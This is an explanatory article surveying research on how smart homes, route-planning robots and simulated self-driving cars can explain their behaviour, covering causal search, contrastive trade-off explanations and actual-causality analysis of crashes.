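These assumptions can change the result. In the second test, Bob has written the rule that turns the lights blue when rain is likely at lunchtime. He sees rain outside, then walks past the meeting room and wonders why its light is orange. The plugin correctly guessed that he expected blue, but Herbold and colleagues do not give the scores. If we keep the numbers from Alice's test and change only who wrote each rule, the formula chooses green for Bob, by 0.55 to 0.50, so the correct guess required different numbers. A household would supply real numbers, but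 nobody has yet shown that they predict what its members expect.

Another of Alice's questions shows a problem with the templates. She arrives one morning and finds the light off instead of green, because the door is not quite closed. The plugin answers that there was motion in the room or that the contact sensor was not closed. It negates the rule's whole condition, "no motion and door closed", without checking which part failed. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that would produce the desired outcome. Under that definition, the plugin would instead tell Alice that the light will turn green if she closes the door.

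The Cologne group also adapts explanations to the person asking. *SmartEx* takes the causal part of an explanation from event logs, documentation and the interfaces programs use to read a device's data, then adds the user's context. In the office laboratory, a separate program supplies information about the users, so Alice and Bob can get different explanations of the same orange light.

### Which cause to mention

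A smart home records far more events than anyone wants to read about, so the explainer also has to choose among possible causes. *What Should I Notice?* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woman who switches on the television in her new living room for the first time, and the lights dim and the blinds go down. She immediately suspects the television because switching it on was the most memorable recent event, even though she doesn't know the automation rules and has never seen this happen before.

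Their method imitates this judgement by measuring how briefly one can describe an event. "The hottest day ever recorded" identifies a day in few words, whereas "the 182nd day of 7 years ago" needs more information and is less memorable. The software searches for the shortest description that fits only one event in its records and measures its length in bits, *K_d*. It compares this with the average length for similar events, *K_exp*. The memorability of an event *e* is the difference:

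*M(e) = |K_exp(e) − K_d(e)|*

When the software looks for a cause, it takes the facts about the effect as given. If the blinds went down in the living room, other events in the living room become easier to describe because specifying the location takes no extra bits. This lets an explainer suggest a cause even when it has no model of the device. But a memorable event can be a coincidence, so the software should present it as a suspicion. If the blinds close every day at sunset and the woman happened to switch on the television then, the method could mislead her in the same way as her intuition.

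A stronger test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Samuel Reyd, a doctoral student at Télécom Paris, is developing methods to run this test. One of them, *CIRCE* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2024), finds a single cause when a user asks, instead of building a causal model of the whole house in advance. It approximates the cause using LIME, the feature-scoring method. In simulated smart homes, it gave relevant answers to various questions and scaled well as the number of variables grew.

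In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) try to find every cause of one particular outcome. This is much harder, because two devices may together cause something that neither would cause alone. Thirty true-or-false facts have more than a billion combinations. Their basic method therefore changes a few facts at a time and uses a model, a simulator, or the physical system itself to check whether the outcome disappears. If the outcome remains, the method estimates how close each change came to preventing it, then extends only the most promising changes. Experts have to design this estimate separately for each kind of system.

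A faster version starts from the outcome, searches among its direct causes and then works back through the causes of those, much as the Spotlight does. Reyd and colleagues tested it on models of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. An exact form of the search found all the causes in about 0.02 seconds with two attackers and 1.23 seconds with ten. That is fast enough to answer a resident, but using the method in a real house requires a map of which things can affect which.

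A missing link in this map does more harm than a false one. On 300 small random models, adding a false link or two to each variable slowed the search, but it still found every cause. When Reyd and colleagues removed up to one real link per variable, the search found the correct set of causes in only 40 per cent of the models, and with up to two missing, in 14 per cent. In the cold bedroom, the missing link is the direct one from the open window to the air temperature. Designers who are unsure whether one device affects another should therefore include the link.

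Houses are set up differently, so no single map fits them all. *Improving Causal Learning Scalability and Performance using Aggregates and Interventions* describes a way to learn the links. The software starts with every possible relation, discards those between variables that do not vary together, and looks for causes among the rest. Interventions, such as switching on the radiator to see whether the thermometer reading changes, help to distinguish causes from coincidences. Such tests are easy in a simulation, but residents may not want the software to experiment with their heating.

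A correct list of causes may still be too long for the user. A heating engineer might want to know about the closed valve, while the resident needs to know about the window. Reyd's thesis therefore includes a filter that selects causes by their relevance to the user. *Finding Relevant Causes in Complex Systems* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents a method that can be adapted to different users and contexts. The thesis summary, *Open Multi-Scale Self-Explanations for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), describes combining the filter with the search and the other methods as future work.

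### Conflicting rules and closed devices

When Bob asked about the orange light, his rule's condition was true because rain was likely, but so was the condition of Alice's rule, which turns the light orange during meetings. The plugin's explanation was that the light was orange instead of blue because the room was occupied. It did not include why Alice's rule had taken priority, so Bob could reasonably conclude that his own was broken.

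The controller at the roadworks avoided this problem because its rules specified which events they forbade. A smart home could avoid it by giving every rule a priority, so that the explanation could include "Meetings take precedence over rain." If the rule that fired last wins, the explanation should include that instead. Bob and Alice would then know that they have to agree on a priority.

Devices from different makers cause another kind of gap. The Paris architecture can translate between them, but only if someone writes a component for each device and its maker gives access to the data. Suppose the radiator takes its commands from the manufacturer's online service. Its component could report that the service switched the heating off, but not why. The outside observers that Blumreiter and colleagues propose for closed machines could detect that this tends to happen when a window is open,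 which would give the resident a useful guess at the reason but not the service's actual rule.

### What one resident learns about another

A parent who reads the explanation "Someone opened the bedroom window at 14:10" also learns that a teenager was at home when she should have been at school. The sensor log already contained this information, but few parents would search it. An explanation puts it in a sentence that may reach someone who only wanted to know about the heating.

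Some methods that make explanations more helpful also make this problem worse. *What Should I Notice?* suggests that a house could use memorability to summarise notable events that happened while its owner was away. Those events would include anything unusual the other residents did. The Cologne plugin needs a record of who wrote each rule and what the system has explained to whom. The Spotlight collects reports from every device, even if control of the house remains spread among them.

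Leaving out details often solves the problem. "The heating is off because the bedroom window is open" gives the parent enough information to close the window, without giving a time or mentioning a person. This does not work if she asks who changed the heating schedule, because answering requires naming the person. A system that adapts its explanations to each user could also limit what each user may learn. But in many homes the person who installed the system will set those limits, and the others need protection from that person too.

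Offices have the same problem. The answer to Bob was harmless because the light is meant to show that the room is in use, but an explanation that named the people in the meeting would not have been harmless.

### Buildings and power grids

In a large building or a power grid, explaining each device separately would be useless as well as intrusive. *Multi-scale model-based explanations for cyber-physical systems*, by Diaconescu, Houzé and colleagues, proposes explaining such systems at a higher level of abstraction. It mentions smart grids among the systems that need this, but its case study is about urban traffic.

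On a power grid, for example, an operator might ask why demand in one district fell at six in the evening. The explainer could list thousands of heaters that switched off, or report that a price rise made the district's homes postpone their heating. The shorter answer is easier to understand and does not reveal what any individual household did. If demand fell much further than the price rise could explain, the operator would need a more detailed explanation, perhaps for a single substation or one maker's thermostats.

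In his thesis, Reyd aims to explain systems such as smart buildings and power grids at several levels. He tested his causal search on much smaller artificial models, so the tests do not show that it would be fast enough for a grid. Explaining at the level of districts would help by reducing the number of variables, but the explainer would then have to detect when one faulty device matters more than the average.

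### Months in a real home

The Paris and Cologne groups tested these explainers in a model house, simulations and an office laboratory, not with families over months of ordinary use. *V-SHiNE* (2026) gives researchers a virtual smart home for evaluating explanations, which makes designs easier to compare. However, it doesn't reproduce physical discomfort, such as being in a cold room, or the reasons people who live together may have to hide things from one another.

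Smart homes can be studied over longer periods. *V-SHiNE* cites a longitudinal study from 2018 on how people's needs for control and accountability in connected homes evolve. A similar trial of explanations could show whether residents still ask for them once they are used to the house, and whether they argue over the explanations they get.

It would also test how well explainers work when a household's rules change. The Cologne plugin checks only rules that still exist. If Alice's partner deletes the rule that warms the bathroom at seven, Alice will still expect a warm bathroom, but the plugin cannot trace her question to the deleted rule. Herbold and colleagues suggest keeping a database of past rules, which would let the plugin tell Alice that the rule no longer exists.

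## Choosing between goals: the robot that justifies its route

Alice's rule and Bob's rule could not both set the colour of the same light, so a fixed priority would have settled the conflict. But many machines have goals that they can satisfy to different degrees. A delivery robot can arrive sooner by cutting through a cluttered corridor, but it is more likely to bump into something there. If it takes the long way round, that is because of how much weight its designers gave to avoiding collisions relative to saving time. The user may disagree with that weighting even if every sensor is working.

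In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018), Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a method for putting this kind of reason into words. They extended it and tested it on people in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020). Their example is a robot that drives through a building and should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of areas where it would disturb people.

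### How the planner chooses

The robot's planner treats the trip as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. A state is the robot's location and speed setting at one moment. In each state the robot has several possible actions, such as driving to a neighbouring location or switching between full and half speed. The model assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each action, because a robot that passes obstacles at full speed will sometimes hit one. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Each action also carries penalties for time, collisions and intrusion.

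A plan for such a process is called a policy, and it assigns an action to every state. The planner calculates what each policy would cost on average. For a policy π and an objective *i*, such as travel time, the expected total from state *s* is

*J_i(s) = QA_i(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · J_i(s′)*

*QA_i* is the amount the next action adds to the total. The sum adds up the expected totals from every state *s′* that may follow, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. An expected total of 0.2 bumps means one bump in five trips on average.

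The planner multiplies the expected total for each objective by a weight and chooses the policy with the lowest sum. Suppose each minute has a weight of 1 and each bump has a weight of 40. The example below uses invented routes and omits intrusion to keep the arithmetic short.

| Route | Time | Expected bumps | Total at 40 per bump | Total at 20 per bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 0.2 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
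| B | 14 minutes | 0.05 | 14 + 2 = 16 | 14 + 1 = 15 |

The robot therefore takes route B. A user who thinks a bump is only as bad as a 20-minute delay would prefer route A.

### Finding the route not taken

The explanation begins with the expected results of the chosen route, which are 14 minutes and 0.05 bumps. For each objective, the software then looks for a route that does better. For time, it might require a trip of at most 11 minutes, reduce the weight on time almost to zero and run the planner again. The planner then finds A, the route with the fewest bumps among those that are fast enough.

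This procedure produces only Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning that no other route improves on them in one respect without being worse in another. This keeps the comparison fair, because comparing B with a route that was both slower and bumpier would make B look good without helping the user understand the robot's priorities.

The software puts the comparison into a sentence template. For route B, the result might be: "I could arrive 4 minutes sooner by taking route A. However, this would raise the expected number of bumps from 0.05 to 0.2. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra bumps." If no other route does better on an objective, the software reports that the chosen route's value for that objective is already the best possible.

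Someone has to decide how much better an alternative should be. If an improvement of one second were enough, the software might offer a route almost identical to B. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore set a larger target but let the planner miss it at a penalty, as long as the alternative still beats the chosen route. They leave open how to set the target and the penalty. Intrusion has no natural unit. The designers assign penalty points to private and semi-private areas, but a total would mean nothing to a user, so the explanation instead gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

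The explanation omits the weight of 40, but the user can still detect that the robot's priorities differ from hers. Route B takes four minutes longer than the alternative and reduces the expected number of bumps by 0.15, so it is the better choice only if avoiding a bump is worth more than 4 / 0.15, or about 27 minutes. A user who would not wait four minutes for that reduction in risk can recognize the mismatch, even if she has never decided how many minutes avoiding a bump is worth.

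She learns only a range for the weight the robot gives a bump. Suppose the software also offers route C, which takes 20 minutes and has no expected bumps. The robot rejected it, so a bump must count for less than 6 / 0.05, or 120 minutes. A user who counts a bump as 30 minutes would agree with the robot about all three routes, but could disagree in another building where avoiding a bump takes 35 extra minutes. Agreement on one trip is therefore weak evidence that the robot's priorities are right in general.

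The explanation is faithful to the planner's reasoning because it uses the same costs and weights as the plan, so it also repeats any mistakes in them. The phrase "not worth the extra bumps" only restates the weight, so a user who wants to know why a bump counts as 40 minutes has to ask whoever set that weight.

### Testing whether people notice a mismatch

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Participants each received a list of prices to treat as their own preferences, such as one dollar per second of travel. They then saw three building maps, each with a route proposed by the robot, and judged whether it was the best route at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios, while in the others the robot had planned with different weights.

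The 49 people in the control group saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also received explanations with one to three alternatives. According to the regression, a typical participant would have the following chances of answering a typical question correctly.

| Robot's weights | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
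| Differ from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

The odds of being correct, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 3.8 times as high for people with explanations. This does not make them 3.8 times more likely to be correct, as the paper states, since 3.8 times 68 per cent is more than 100 per cent. The effect is still large and statistically significant. Explanations also raised participants' confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

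People who received no explanations did worse than chance when the robot's weights were wrong. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) reports that this group tended to agree with the robot. They were also no less confident when the weights were wrong, so they had little sense that there was a problem.

This study provides better evidence than those of underwater vehicles and drones because it has a control group and scores each judgement against a known answer. It also suggests that explanations can protect people from accepting a machine's mistakes when people have a good way to check them. The robot's explanation included another route that participants could evaluate for themselves, whereas viewers could check the drone's report that it was tracking a person only against a poor video.

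The wording of the explanations may have contributed little. The study did not test a plain list of the alternatives with their times and collisions, which might have worked just as well. Even with explanations, a quarter of answers were wrong when the robot's weights differed from the user's. One possible cause is that the software uses the robot's weights to choose the alternatives, so the route that suits the user best may not be among them.

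### Asking for a particular alternative

Garlan describes an extension, still in progress in 2021, that would let a user propose another route by asking "Why not this way?" The planner treats her question as a constraint and finds the best plan that follows her route. The software then shows her that plan's drawbacks, and she can refine the question. The constraint can also set the order of events, for example by requiring the robot to wait until somebody moves an obstacle.

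The doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same idea to systems that mix discrete actions with continuous quantities. A user can ask why the plan does not replace one action with another, leave an action out, or perform it before a certain time. The software changes the model so that any valid plan must include the change the user asked about, then plans again and compares the results.

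If the planner fails to find a plan, the user's suggestion may still be possible, because no general procedure can always determine whether a plan exists for a hybrid system. Sarwar adds a separate check that can prove, within set bounds, that there is no such plan. This is important for trust, because users have reason to react differently to "That cannot be done" than to "I did not find a way."

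Newer work also compares plans on their merits. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that takes road A because another route might have taken longer. That explanation is enough if only time matters, but when there are several objectives, the user also needs to know what the vehicle gave up to save time. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) comes closer to explaining such trade-offs. It gives a robot a formal vocabulary for comparing two plans, for example by which is shorter, safer or closer to people's preferences, and builds an account of how they differ.

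### Weights that few people can state

Participants in the route study had exact prices, but few people know how many minutes a bump is worth to them. Asking them to weight the objectives by percentage instead can give badly wrong results. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two routes. One has a length of 3.4 and passes through private and semi-private areas. The other has a length of 4 and more obstructions, but disturbs nobody. The planner scores each route from 0 to 1 on each objective by comparing its cost with the worst route's, then adds the weighted scores.

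With equal weights, the planner takes the longer route. If a user then raises the weight of time to 60 per cent and leaves 20 per cent each for collisions and intrusion, the same formula still favours the longer route, by 0.20 to 0.19. This is because the longer route avoids all the intrusion, while the shorter one saves only 15 per cent of the time. A user who thought she had told the robot to hurry would be baffled. An explanation that named the shorter route and gave its time, collisions and intrusion would help her more than a display of her own percentages.

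People find it easier to compare objectives two at a time. Garlan's presentation includes a tool that asks several people to do this, checks whether their answers are consistent and suggests how they could reach agreement. The tool also addresses a problem that the route study leaves out, which is that the robot disturbs people other than the person who sends it. If an explanation helps the sender match the robot to her own priorities, the robot could go through other people's offices more often. The tool protects the people in those offices only if somebody includes them in the negotiation.

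*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) avoids weights. Its software identifies which goals cannot be met together and lets the user decide which to give up. If a user asks how to find time to cook dinner, it might answer that she would have to cancel the children's sports match. In the main test, 131 people recruited online planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals, among which there were 224 conflicts. Half chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers, while the others could talk to a large language model that passed their questions to the planning software.

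The conversation did not produce significantly better plans. Participants who used it averaged 20.8 points out of 27, against 20.5 for the others, though they rated the explanations as more helpful. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the final version suggested some, and these suggestions made up 62 per cent of the questions asked. A household robot that only waits for questions may therefore leave its users with plans they would have rejected.

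### Plans too large to compare

Policies are harder to compare than routes because a policy sets an action for every state the robot might reach. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) notes that a large model may contain hundreds of thousands of states. It proposes explaining the robot's action only in critical states, where the choice greatly affects the result. For example, a robot would explain why it turned off the main corridor but not each metre it drove afterwards.

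Wohlrab and colleagues instead try to show how the weights affect plans in general. They run the planner with many combinations of weights, group the resulting plans and train a decision tree to find the choices that separate the groups. In Garlan's presentation, such groups have names like "the fast" and "the balanced". A designer could use them to see that a small change in one weight moves the robot into a different group. Explanations of single trips would reveal this only by luck. Grouping the plans loses some detail, and the designer still has to judge which group is acceptable.

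Blumreiter and colleagues point out that the 2018 method does not identify which situations need an explanation or adapt its answers to the user. It would justify an ordinary trip as thoroughly as a surprising one.

### Learned behaviour without separate goals

The method depends on a planner that tracks time, collisions and intrusion separately. A robot that learns by trial and error usually receives a single reward that combines them, so it has no separate totals to report. Sukkerd and colleagues mention work that splits the reward into meaningful parts so that individual actions can be compared. *What are my options?* (2025) proposes explaining a learned agent by showing diverse alternatives that are nearly as good as its own choice.

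Designers can also keep the goals separate from the start. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains lorry-driving policies that take the weights for safety, time and energy as an input. Changing the weights produces another policy, which could serve as the alternative in an explanation. However, the figures in such an explanation would be learned estimates and could be badly wrong in situations that were rare in training.

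Some robots learn the weights themselves by watching people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup. She concentrates on keeping it upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. In their model, the probability that she demonstrates a movement τ is

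*P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))*

Here *φ_i* measures a feature of the movement (such as distance from the laptop), *θ_i* is how much she cares about it, and *β_i* is how consistently she attended to it. If *β_i* is zero, the product is zero whatever *θ_i* is, so her demonstrations contain no information about how much she cares about that feature.

The software looks for features that vary more in her demonstrations than they would if she had been paying attention to them. The robot then tells her which features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such explanations than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. This method reveals the mismatch before the robot acts on it, whereas the route explanation reveals it only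 after the robot has a plan she can dispute. But the robot can ask only about features on a list prepared in advance, so if the list leaves out the laptop, the robot may still carry coffee too close to it.

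## Explaining a failure: which obstacles made the car crash

If a robot spills coffee on a laptop, its owner will want to know what caused the spill, whatever the robot was trying to do. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) look for such causes in the crashes of a simulated self-driving car. The car drives along a track with round obstacles on it. A neural network steers the car using images from a laser scanner, and was trained to reach the end of the track without a collision.

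After a crash, it is easy to see which obstacle the car hit but harder to tell which others caused it to take that path. The researchers, from King's College London and Rice University, try to find out without looking inside the network. They remove obstacles, rerun the simulation and check whether the same crash happens.

### One fire, two matches

The simplest test of a cause is the but-for test, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. A is a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two arsonists drop lit matches in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, so by this test neither arsonist caused it.

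The test also gives the wrong answer when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

Actual causality, a theory developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, handles both cases. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory's three conditions for calling a set of facts the cause of an outcome. First, the facts and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, some change to the surrounding circumstances must leave the outcome as it was but make it depend on those facts. Third, no smaller set of facts may meet the first two conditions. For the first arsonist, the change is to take away the second match, so that the forest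 still burns but only because of the first.

Elimelech and colleagues build on two ideas from this theory. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of inputs that reproduces the outcome on its own. For the car, the inputs are obstacles, and a set *V* is enough for the crash if

*(M, u₀) ⊨ [V = 1](O = 1)*

Here *M* is the causal model, *u₀* is the empty track, *V = 1* means that the obstacles in *V* are back in their places, and *O = 1* means that the original crash happens again. The set *V* must also be minimal, so no smaller part of it would reproduce the crash. The forest fire has two sufficient explanations, each with a single match.

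*Responsibility* measures how much one input matters. In the group's later, clearer wording, it depends on the smallest set of inputs that contains the given input and whose removal would change the outcome, where every member is needed for that change. If the set has *n* members, the input's responsibility is 1/*n*. Preventing the fire would require removing both matches, so each arsonist has a responsibility of 1/2. A lone arsonist would have a responsibility of 1, and an input that belongs to no such set has 0.

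This kind of responsibility is a count and doesn't measure blame. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) deals with blame by questioning a driving program about a crash in which the car perceived another car's turn signal and moved without right of way. Only the program's reasoning can show whether the car moved because it reasonably expected the other car to turn or with reckless indifference to the risk.

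### What counts as the same crash

Researchers had applied these ideas to image classifiers, blacking out pixels to find the smallest part of a picture that still gets the same label. Elimelech and colleagues made three changes to adapt this approach to a machine that moves through an environment.

Only obstacles that the car observed can be part of an explanation. A classifier receives the whole picture at once, but a car that crashes early never observes the obstacles at the end of the track. These unobserved obstacles stay on the track during the tests because they can still rule out an explanation. If the car drives past the original crash site and hits one of them, the remaining observed obstacles were not enough to cause the original crash.

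The shape of the track is fixed. An engineer can delete an obstacle, but a track must have some width and some curve, so these can't be removed. Elimelech and colleagues treat them as an implicit part of every explanation, on the grounds that a different track would arguably mean a different kind of failure. As a result, a bend too tight for the controller will never appear among the causes, however much it contributed.

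Two crashes count as the same failure if the car hits the same obstacle. In one example, the track had four obstacles and the car crashed before it observed the third and fourth. With the second obstacle removed, the car still crashed, but in a different way. If any crash counted as the same failure, the method would wrongly conclude that the second obstacle played no part in the original crash. Requiring the car to follow exactly the same path would be too strict, because even the smallest change to the scene alters the path a little. Users have to decide for each machine which failures count as the same.

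The model contains only the obstacles and the outcome, so it cannot represent one cause producing the outcome before another could. An obstacle beyond the crash site is like Billy because it might have stopped the car if an earlier one had not. The rules about observed obstacles and matching crashes keep most such obstacles out of the explanation. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a model of the order of events would be more accurate, but it would take much more computation.

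### Two ways to search

The exhaustive search simulates the track with every combination of the observed obstacles and keeps the smallest combination that reproduces the crash. Each extra obstacle doubles the number of simulations, so *n* observed obstacles require 2ⁿ simulations.

The guided search uses responsibility to decide where to look first:

1. It removes random groups of observed obstacles, for example 200 times, and simulates each result.
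2. It keeps the groups whose removal changed the crash and discards any that contain a smaller such group.
3. It estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest remaining group that contains it, and ranks the obstacles.
4. It simulates the track with only the top-ranked obstacle, then the top two, and so on until the original crash returns.
5. In an optional last step, it tries every combination within that set to find a smaller explanation.

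Elimelech and colleagues compared the two on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. They found the crashes with software that searches for scenes in which the car fails. The figures below are medians, and the guided searches used 200 samples.

| Obstacles on the track | Simulations, exhaustive | Simulations, guided with last step | Explanation size, both | Simulations, guided without last step | Explanation size without last step |
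|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 2 | 205 | 5 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 2.5 | 206 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 3 | 207 | 7 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 3 | 207 | 7.5 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash, even on a track with 15. Without the last step, the explanations were more than twice as long.

Elimelech and colleagues write that the guided search with the last step took less effort than the exhaustive one. Their figures support this only for 12 and 15 obstacles, where the guided search needed about a third as many simulations. With six or nine obstacles, it needed more. If step 4 stops at *k* obstacles, the guided search needs about 200 + *k* + 2ᵏ simulations. For 12 obstacles, *k* was typically 7, which gives 200 + 7 + 128 = 335. If the car observed seven obstacles or fewer, the exhaustive search needs at most 128 simulations, fewer than the guided search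 uses for sampling alone.

Taking fewer samples helps only up to a point. With 100 samples, the guided search needed slightly fewer simulations than the alternative at nine obstacles (177) but more at 15 (1,261), because the poorer ranking left more combinations to try at the end. Each group had only eight crashes, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

### What to remove, and how far to move it

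A set of obstacles may be enough to cause a crash even though removing them would not prevent it. The June paper computed only sufficient explanations and left necessary ones for later. In October 2026, the same group's *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defined a *necessary explanation* as a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome.

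In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect, as with the arsonists. Removing both prevents it, so together they are a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, so in the experiments the researchers did not allow the search to remove the obstacle that the car had hit.

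They tested the search in two driving simulators with 15 to 19 obstacles. On every type of track, it needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied widely. On one type it cut the number from 447 to 97, and on another only from 340 to 324.

The second October paper addresses a cruder simplification in the June experiments, which treated each obstacle as either present or absent and did not consider moving it by a few centimetres. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) lets the search move obstacles and redefines responsibility as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that alters the outcome. An obstacle scores close to 1 if moving it slightly is enough to avert the crash.

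One of their crashes shows why the new measure helps. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are the only sufficient explanation, yet removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5 would also have prevented the crash. Under the old measure, all five have a responsibility of 1, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Under the new one, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 score 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, while 0 and 5 score 0.36 and 0.38. The example also shows how oddly a neural network can behave. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to crash the car on an otherwise empty track, but when all the obstacles are present, removing 0 or 5 prevents the crash.

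### Robots that learn why they fail

All these searches start from scratch after every crash. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) instead had a robot learn in advance what causes it to succeed or fail at stacking one cube on another. They simulated 20,000 attempts with random sideways offsets, drop heights and colours, and used the results to train a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities. The network linked success to the offsets and the height but not to the colours.

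When the robot fails, the software changes the offsets and the height in small steps until it reaches the nearest combination with a predicted chance of success above 80 per cent. In one example, the robot dropped the cube from a height of 5 centimetres and 1.5 centimetres off centre, with a 58 per cent chance of success. Lowering the drop to the next range of heights raised this to 91 per cent, so the explanation was that the cube "was stacked too high". Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked. The robot reports only the first solution the search finds, so its owner could fix the height without learning about the offset.

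Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then compared the network with two real robots, which each made 180 attempts. They report 70 per cent accuracy for the cubes and 72 per cent for a second task, in which a robot dropped balls into containers. These figures measure how closely the predicted chances of success matched the real ones; nobody measured what share of the explanations were right. The predictions for the cubes were least accurate at greater heights, where real cubes fell off more often than simulated ones. A robot might therefore recommend a slightly lower drop that would also fail. In the ball task, the researchers could not determine the direction of four links in the graph from the data, so they set them by hand.

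The same approach can trace faults to a robot's settings. *CaRE* (2023) learns which configuration options affect results such as energy use and mission success, then ranks the options by their effect to find the one that caused a fault.

### Opening up the machine

None of these methods can identify a broken part, because they don't examine the controller's internal workings. Engineers who have the design can examine them. *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) presents a debugger for models built in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems. The debugger records the internal signals during test runs and learns rules that hold whenever the system works. It then reports where and when a failed run first broke them.

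One test of the debugger used a model of an aircraft's elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Two position sensors on the left side failed, one after two seconds and the other after four. The system's backups could handle one failure but not both. From the model's 426 signals, the debugger picked out 19, in one cluster at two seconds and another at four. An engineer who followed the first cluster would find the first faulty sensor, which had failed before anything visibly went wrong.

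The debugger found the exact origin of three of the four planted faults. It missed the fourth, which altered only the timing of a gear change, because its rules describe which values are normal but not when they should occur. The order of events also does not establish which event caused another. Three industry engineers reviewed the output and all said they would try the tool, but two could not clearly tell from it what had caused what.

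### From cause to repair

An explanation of a crash reduces risk only if someone uses it, most directly to locate a weakness. If three obstacles out of 15 are enough to cause the crash, an engineer can ignore the rest of the track and study how the controller handles one spot.

She can also turn one crash into many tests, which helps because a well-trained controller rarely fails. She can keep the three obstacles in place, vary everything else to look for more scenes with the same failure, and then check that a new version of the controller handles them all. Otherwise the new version might handle only the original scene.

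Necessary explanations help her find the nearest scene in which the car does not crash, because she needs to move only the obstacles they contain. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues compared this method with DeCaF, a tool from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) that looks for the smallest changes that make a failing test pass. Their method found closer scenes on almost every track. On one long, winding track with 19 obstacles, its average distance from the original scene was 0.34, against 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random search. But DeCaF is designed for signals in Simulink models, so tests on obstacle courses may understate how well it works. Unlike the other method, DeCaF also generalises from its changes to conditions under which the system should behave correctly.

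A warehouse operator can move obstacles out of the way by rearranging the shelves, but a carmaker cannot clear the roads and has to change the controller. Lu and colleagues therefore look for causes in the controller's behaviour. In their test case, a simulated car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill by a deadline. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. The car, driven by a neural network, missed the deadline.

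The method divides the possible combinations of position and speed into 252 cells and treats the network's output in each cell as a possible cause. It tries random outputs until the car succeeds, then moves each output as close to its original value as it can without making the car fail again. The remaining changes are both the actual cause of the failure and the repair.

The repaired controller reached the top in time, but the repair changed 153 of the 252 cells. The result is close to a new controller, and it gives an engineer little idea of what the old one was doing wrong. The guarantee also covers only the starting position used in the search, so a repair like this needs tests from other positions before anyone relies on it.

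### The need for a simulator

The crash searches replay one scene hundreds of times with small changes. Nobody can do this with a real accident, so the searches rely on a simulator, and their explanations are only as accurate as that simulator. If the simulated car swerves where a real one would brake, the search will find the causes of a different crash from the real one. Even in the simple case of dropping a cube, the simulated and real results differed.

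Applying actual causality after a real accident also requires sensors and logs that show what happened, as *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) points out. To examine the Cruise accident this way, engineers would need a recording of the scene and a believable simulation of the Nissan and the pedestrian as well as the Cruise car.

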